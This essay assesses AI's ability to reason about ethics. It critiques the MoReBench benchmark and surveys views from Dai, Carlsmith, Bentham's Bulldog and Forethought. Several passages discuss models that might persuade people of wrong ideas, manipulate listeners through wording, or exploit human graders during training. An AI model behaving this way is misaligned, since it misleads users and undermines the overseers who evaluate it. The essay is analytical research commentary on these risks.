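Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, so for them an AI succeeds if it reaches the true answer about presumed consent. Anti-realists deny that there are such truths. Many of them would say that an AI succeeds if it helps people reach the view they would endorse after careful reflection, which may differ from person to person. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, argues that this second goal would be easier to achieve, because one can verify what people would care about in other circumstances. But such verification is possible only in principle, since nobody can put a person through ideal reflection and record the result.

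Moral realists and anti-realists can both value an answer that gets the facts right, identifies what is at stake and explains the weight given to each consideration. A test could grade those qualities without requiring a particular verdict.

### Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MOREBENCH* (October 2025) introduced a test of this kind, MoReBench, with 1,000 moral scenarios. In 58.6% of them the AI advises someone, such as a person wondering whether to eat a friend's unappealing meal out of politeness. In the rest the AI itself must act, for instance as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, nearly two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, about 23 per scenario. A second expert reviewed each scenario's criteria.

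Every criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically detrimental. An answer gets 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. A formula with these properties is

> score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

The minus signs are ignored when adding up. Suppose a hospital asks an AI whether to take organs from a dead patient who never opted out but whose family objects. A small rubric might look like this:

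| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the patient's own wishes are unknown | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Weighs the lives saved against the family's distress | +2 | No | 0 |
| Suggests asking people who knew the patient | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Advises the hospital to mislead the family | −3 | No | 3 |

The answer scores 100 × 7/9, or about 78. The formula printed in *MOREBENCH* counts each criterion as 1 or −1, which does not produce the 0 to 100 range the paper describes. It is therefore safer to use the published scores to compare answers than to read them as percentages.

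A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To test possible judges, two experts marked the same answers from three models, giving 7,176 answer-criterion pairs. The experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75. GPT-oss-120b had an F1 of 76.3% on the group of answers where it did worst. GPT-5 reached 77.5% but cost about 80 times as much. Both models still made many mistakes, even though finding a particular point in a text is much easier than deciding which of two arguments is stronger.

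### Good arguments for opposite conclusions

A rubric written by one expert and reviewed by another could easily favour the conclusion those two prefer. To check for this, the researchers took 30 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality for one action, chosen at random in each scenario. Five other experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite action. The high-quality arguments scored 0.53 on average in the first group and 0.55 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Low-, medium- and high-quality arguments received significantly different scores.

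This is encouraging, but comparing averages is a weaker test than it looks. Suppose every rubric gave 0.70 to a good argument for the expert's preferred action and 0.40 to an equally good argument against it. Because the actions were assigned at random, each group would argue for the preferred action about half the time, so the bias would cancel out and both groups would average about 0.55. A stronger check would be to ask experts which action they favour before they write the rubric, then compare the two scores within each scenario.

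### What the results say about mathematics and moral reasoning

The researchers graded the reasoning traces of 14 models on 500 of the scenarios. The experts had sorted the criteria into five groups:

| What the criteria cover | Share of all criteria | Average satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Explaining how the considerations weigh against one another | 24.2% | 47.9% |
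| Helping with the decision | 16.1% | 50.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

The text of *MOREBENCH* gives 41.5% for weighing considerations, but the 14 scores it lists average 47.9%. Either way, models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at anything else tested.

The paper claims that results in mathematics, code and science do not predict moral reasoning. The researchers compared MoReBench scores with results from a mathematics exam (AIME), a coding test, a very hard general exam and a ranking based on users' preferences. The correlations all fell between −0.245 and 0.216, which the researchers called negligible.

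With only 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The measured correlation of 0.216 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. So the study did not find that models better at mathematics are also better at moral reasoning, but it could easily have missed a fairly strong connection.

The traces may also not be comparable. Companies that keep their models' weights private often release only summaries of traces, which may leave out points in the full versions. Google's three Gemini models satisfied between 27% and 39% of the criteria in every group except harm avoidance, while two Qwen3 models, whose full traces are public, satisfied between 61% and 71%. Summaries can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 did much better than Gemini. Some traces are also just plans for an answer. One from Claude Opus 4.1 proposes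 a balanced analysis with practical solutions but doesn't say what the solutions are. It loses marks for unhelpfulness even if the answer that followed was helpful.

In the five model families with several sizes, the smallest model scored highest in three and the middle one in two. The researchers think this is because small models spell out more of their steps, so their longer traces meet more criteria. When they corrected for length by dividing each score by the length of the trace, the largest model came first in four of the five families. This correction is crude, because a trace of 2,000 characters has to score twice as much as one of 1,000 to rank equally. Still, the ranking depends so heavily on length that it is weak evidence about whether larger models reason better about morality.

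### Coverage or sound reasoning

The effect of length suggests that MoReBench may mostly measure how many considerations a model mentions. The largest group of criteria tests for exactly that. About 90% of the total weight rewards a trace for containing something, and about 10% penalises it for a fault. The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied had nearly the same balance, and the model trained on them learned to write answers that were more complete but less accurate. Scores on the different groups of criteria are also correlated. A model that identifies many considerations usually scores well for weighing them too, as one would expect if both scores depend on how much it writes.

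Coverage has some value, since someone deciding about a dead patient's organs would want to know that the family might have heard the patient express a wish. The criteria on weighing considerations also require more than a list. But a judge that checks for an explanation of why saving lives outweighs the family's distress may accept any sentence that offers one, even if the reason given does not support the claim.

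The experts' low-quality arguments scored lower than their good ones, so the rubrics do detect some difference in quality, but this may be only because the low-quality arguments mentioned fewer considerations. A researcher could test this by breaking one inference in each good argument while keeping its considerations and length the same. If the scores didn't change, the rubrics would be measuring coverage. Until someone runs such a test, a high score is good evidence that a model notices what matters in a dilemma, but weaker evidence that its reasoning is sound.

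### Reasoning within a moral theory

A companion set, MoReBench-Theory, avoids part of the difficulty by specifying which moral theory the model should use. There is no agreed test of whether utilitarianism is correct, but it is much easier to judge whether an argument applies it properly. The set has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories.

Models did best with Kantian deontology, which requires people to act on principles that everyone could follow (65.9% on average), and with Bentham's act utilitarianism, which favours the act that produces the most pleasure and the least pain (64.8%). They did worse with Aristotle's virtue ethics, which starts from good character (58.0%), and David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to (56.7%). Scores ranged from 27.9% to 74.7% on virtue ethics, and from 41.3% to 72% on T. M. Scanlon's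 contractualism, which is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

The researchers suggest that models were trained on more text about the first two theories, or that training on human preferences happens to favour them. Another possible explanation is that each theory had its own scenarios and rubrics, and some sets may have been harder. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between models but not for differences in difficulty between these sets. If the gap is real, a model asked to look at a dilemma from several points of view may make the utilitarian case seem stronger only because it is better at writing that case.

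### Persuasive before competent

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, has warned for years that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI's attempts at philosophy to the hands drawn by image generators of the time, which often had four or six fingers in otherwise impressive pictures. Good examples of hands and of philosophy were both scarce in the training data. But anyone can spot a six-fingered hand, and developers can photograph more hands if they need examples, whereas good philosophy is slow to produce and people disagree about which philosophy is good. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as might be expected when people can see the mistakes.

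Dai worries more that AI will hold philosophy back. In later comments, Dai argues that a model may learn to invent plausible ideas and convince people of them before it can tell whether they are right. It may also persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues lend this some support, since the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. But those experiments concerned claims that a fact-checker could look up. Listeners might find a bad philosophical argument even harder to catch, or philosophers might be harder to fool than the public.

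More arguments do not necessarily settle a philosophical question. Dai describes a philosophical debate as a tree of arguments, replies and replies to the replies. If each argument has five serious replies, the sixth round alone contains 5^6 = 15,625 replies. Nobody knows how much of the tree people must explore before the answer is clear, and philosophers who have read the same part of it still reach different conclusions. AI could extend the tree far faster than people can read it. Dai expects many people to respond by letting the AI draw the conclusion as well, which is safe only if the AI has good judgement about philosophy.

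How much one shares this worry depends partly on how different philosophy is from science. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes the view of Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, that philosophy is a science like the others, with overlapping methods and progress made in small steps by many researchers. If he is right, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The essay leans towards Dai's view. A reply to it points out that logic and set theory describe mathematical reasoning fairly precisely, while philosophy has nothing comparable.

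Dai also sees reason to hope that AI will speed up philosophy more than science, because science may have to wait for experiments while philosophy can proceed by thought alone. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposes comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training, which would give some evidence about whether current training widens the gap.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

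In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, classifies research by how it can be checked. Some research gets feedback from experiments, and some can be checked with formal methods such as proofs. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which includes philosophy, political argument and predictions about the distant future.

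Ethics is an extreme case even among fields where answers are hard to check. Forecasters can test their methods on questions whose answers are now known, but nobody observes that a moral theory was right. Researchers can record how moral opinion changes and where people come to agree, but the agreement might be mistaken.

Carlsmith is interested in philosophy because people use it to extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. They try out a principle, compare it with their intuitions about particular cases, and adjust both until the two agree. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. An AI will have to do something similar whenever it faces a situation its makers didn't anticipate. Since there may be no objectively correct way to do this, Carlsmith wants AI to do it in the way people would endorse on reflection, and calls this "human-like philosophy".

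Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example. People agree that brainwashing is wrong, but they disagree about when emotional rhetoric becomes manipulative. An AI that could predict how its listener would react to each possible wording would face this problem constantly. It couldn't always ask the listener whether a message is manipulative, because it might know that one wording of the question would get a yes and another a no. So the AI needs to apply the concept of manipulation well by itself, in cases that people may not be able to understand.

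Carlsmith separates the ability to do such philosophy from the disposition to do it. Sufficiently advanced AI will probably have the ability, since it will know how people reason about ethics. The harder part is getting it to reason that way when nobody can easily check. Carlsmith suggests collecting good examples of people extending a principle to a new case, having the best human philosophers grade models' reasoning, and studying what models conclude when they have time to reflect. Carlsmith also plays down the stakes of most philosophical mistakes, because people often get everyday questions about honesty wrong without disaster, and a mistake is catastrophic only if it becomes permanent.

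In the comments on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Dai replies that these methods may not be good enough. Human grading is slow and expensive, and a very capable model might learn to exploit the graders. Dai also objects to the goal of human-like philosophy, because philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that many of their methods must be wrong. A developer must therefore either impose one tradition on everybody else or somehow reproduce them all, including their mistakes. Carlsmith acknowledges that different people might reflect in different ways, but leaves open whose way an AI should follow. That omission matters a good deal for a tool that judges arguments on contested questions, because its users will come from many traditions.

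### Two plans for doing better

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The main reason is that people already seem to know things they can't verify. For example, almost everyone is sure that the universe did not begin five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Evolution did not select for this ability, so it must have come with general intelligence, and the same might happen in AI. The writer judges current models' answers to be better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'.

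One plan relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to write. Human philosophers would grade the first models on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions. Training would then produce models slightly better than the philosophers, and these would grade the next generation. In a podcast, Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough. The self-judged tournament on moral dilemmas is a small warning of how it might fail, since the model became firmer without becoming better at moral judgement.

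The other plan, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to train several AI systems to reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to simple general principles. Developers would see which system does best on questions with known answers, then use that system for the unverifiable questions. Finnveden proposed something similar for long-range forecasts.

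The plan's weakness is easiest to see in the argument about organ donation. Testing systems on science and forecasting might identify the one that best predicts how presumed consent affects transplants. But two systems could predict this equally well and still disagree about whether the law may presume consent, because one started from the value of life and the other from control over one's own body. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a good method may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. Agreement among all the systems would be somewhat reassuring, but they might agree because they had learned from the same texts.

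### Clarifying or merely satisfying

Some philosophers already find AI helpful. Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Metaphilosophy* that it could affect their field as much as the invention of writing did. The notes to an episode of Wiblin's podcast describe ChatGPT as "absurdly useful" for analytic philosophy. Kaufman (2026) observes in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that many colleagues sympathise with those who use AI in their research but still feel the need to make excuses.

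Enthusiasm of this kind is hard to interpret because, as Forethought warned, a clarification can feel helpful without being right, and rewarding that feeling may train a model to persuade. Forethought calls the broader danger "epistemic misalignment", meaning that powerful tools lead people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing. For example, people who relied on a bad analysis of whether AI systems are conscious might hand the future to systems that feel nothing, or mistreat conscious ones.

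Forethought suggests looking for training methods that researchers have some independent reason to trust, such as letting a model improve by competing against itself under rules that favour the truth, but it admits that it has no clear picture of the solution. A more modest test would measure whether a clarification helps its readers. Suppose a model distinguishes between consenting to something and merely failing to object. A week after people read its explanation, researchers could ask them to sort ten new cases, and compare them with people who had read an equally pleasant but empty passage. If the first group sorted the cases no more consistently, the distinction probably hadn't clarified much. Consistent sorting would not prove that the distinction was a good one, but the test would catch some cases where readers were satisfied without understanding.

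### Proofs in moral philosophy

Part of moral philosophy can be checked as strictly as mathematics, because economists and philosophers have proved theorems about what moral principles imply and which are compatible. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that if individuals and society all choose rationally, in a precise sense, and society respects unanimous preferences, then society must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual welfare. Other theorems show that certain attractive principles cannot all be satisfied at once.

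An example from population ethics, which asks how the number of people affects the value of an outcome, needs only simple arithmetic. Let a welfare of 100 stand for an excellent life and a welfare of 1 or 2 for a life barely worth living. Here are three principles that many people find plausible:

1. If we add people whose lives are worth living and affect nobody else, the result is at least as good as before.
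2. If two worlds have the same number of people, and one has more total welfare and shares it equally, that one is better.
3. A huge population with lives barely worth living is never better than a smaller population with excellent lives.

Now compare three worlds:

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 100 people at 100 and 9,900 people at 1 | 19,900 |
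| C | 10,000 people at 2 | 20,000 |

The first principle implies that B is at least as good as A, and the second implies that C is better than B. It follows that C is better than A, which contradicts the third principle. Anyone who accepts all three principles must either contradict themselves or deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. The philosopher Derek Parfit made puzzles of this kind famous in 1984, and in 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved an impossibility theorem for population ethics whose principles are each hard to reject on their own.

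Current models are well suited to helping with such work because they can write a proof, translate it into Lean for checking, and search many combinations of principles for ones that conflict. The mathematics is usually far easier than what AI has already proved, but choosing the principles is harder. A model can easily prove something trivial by building the conclusion into a definition or restating a known theorem in new words. People must also confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, as with the Riemann hypothesis, and a phrase such as "a life barely worth living" is much harder to define precisely than the zeros of a function.

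Even a perfect proof that principles conflict can't show which one to give up. Utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare reject the third principle and accept that C is better than A. Others reject the first, because they think that adding people with poor lives can make a world worse. A model can help by working out what each choice would imply for other questions, such as decisions about having children. Some people will change their minds when they see those implications, and others will accept them. The arguer who wanted to presume consent had a similar choice between narrowing the premise and giving up the rule about patients' records.
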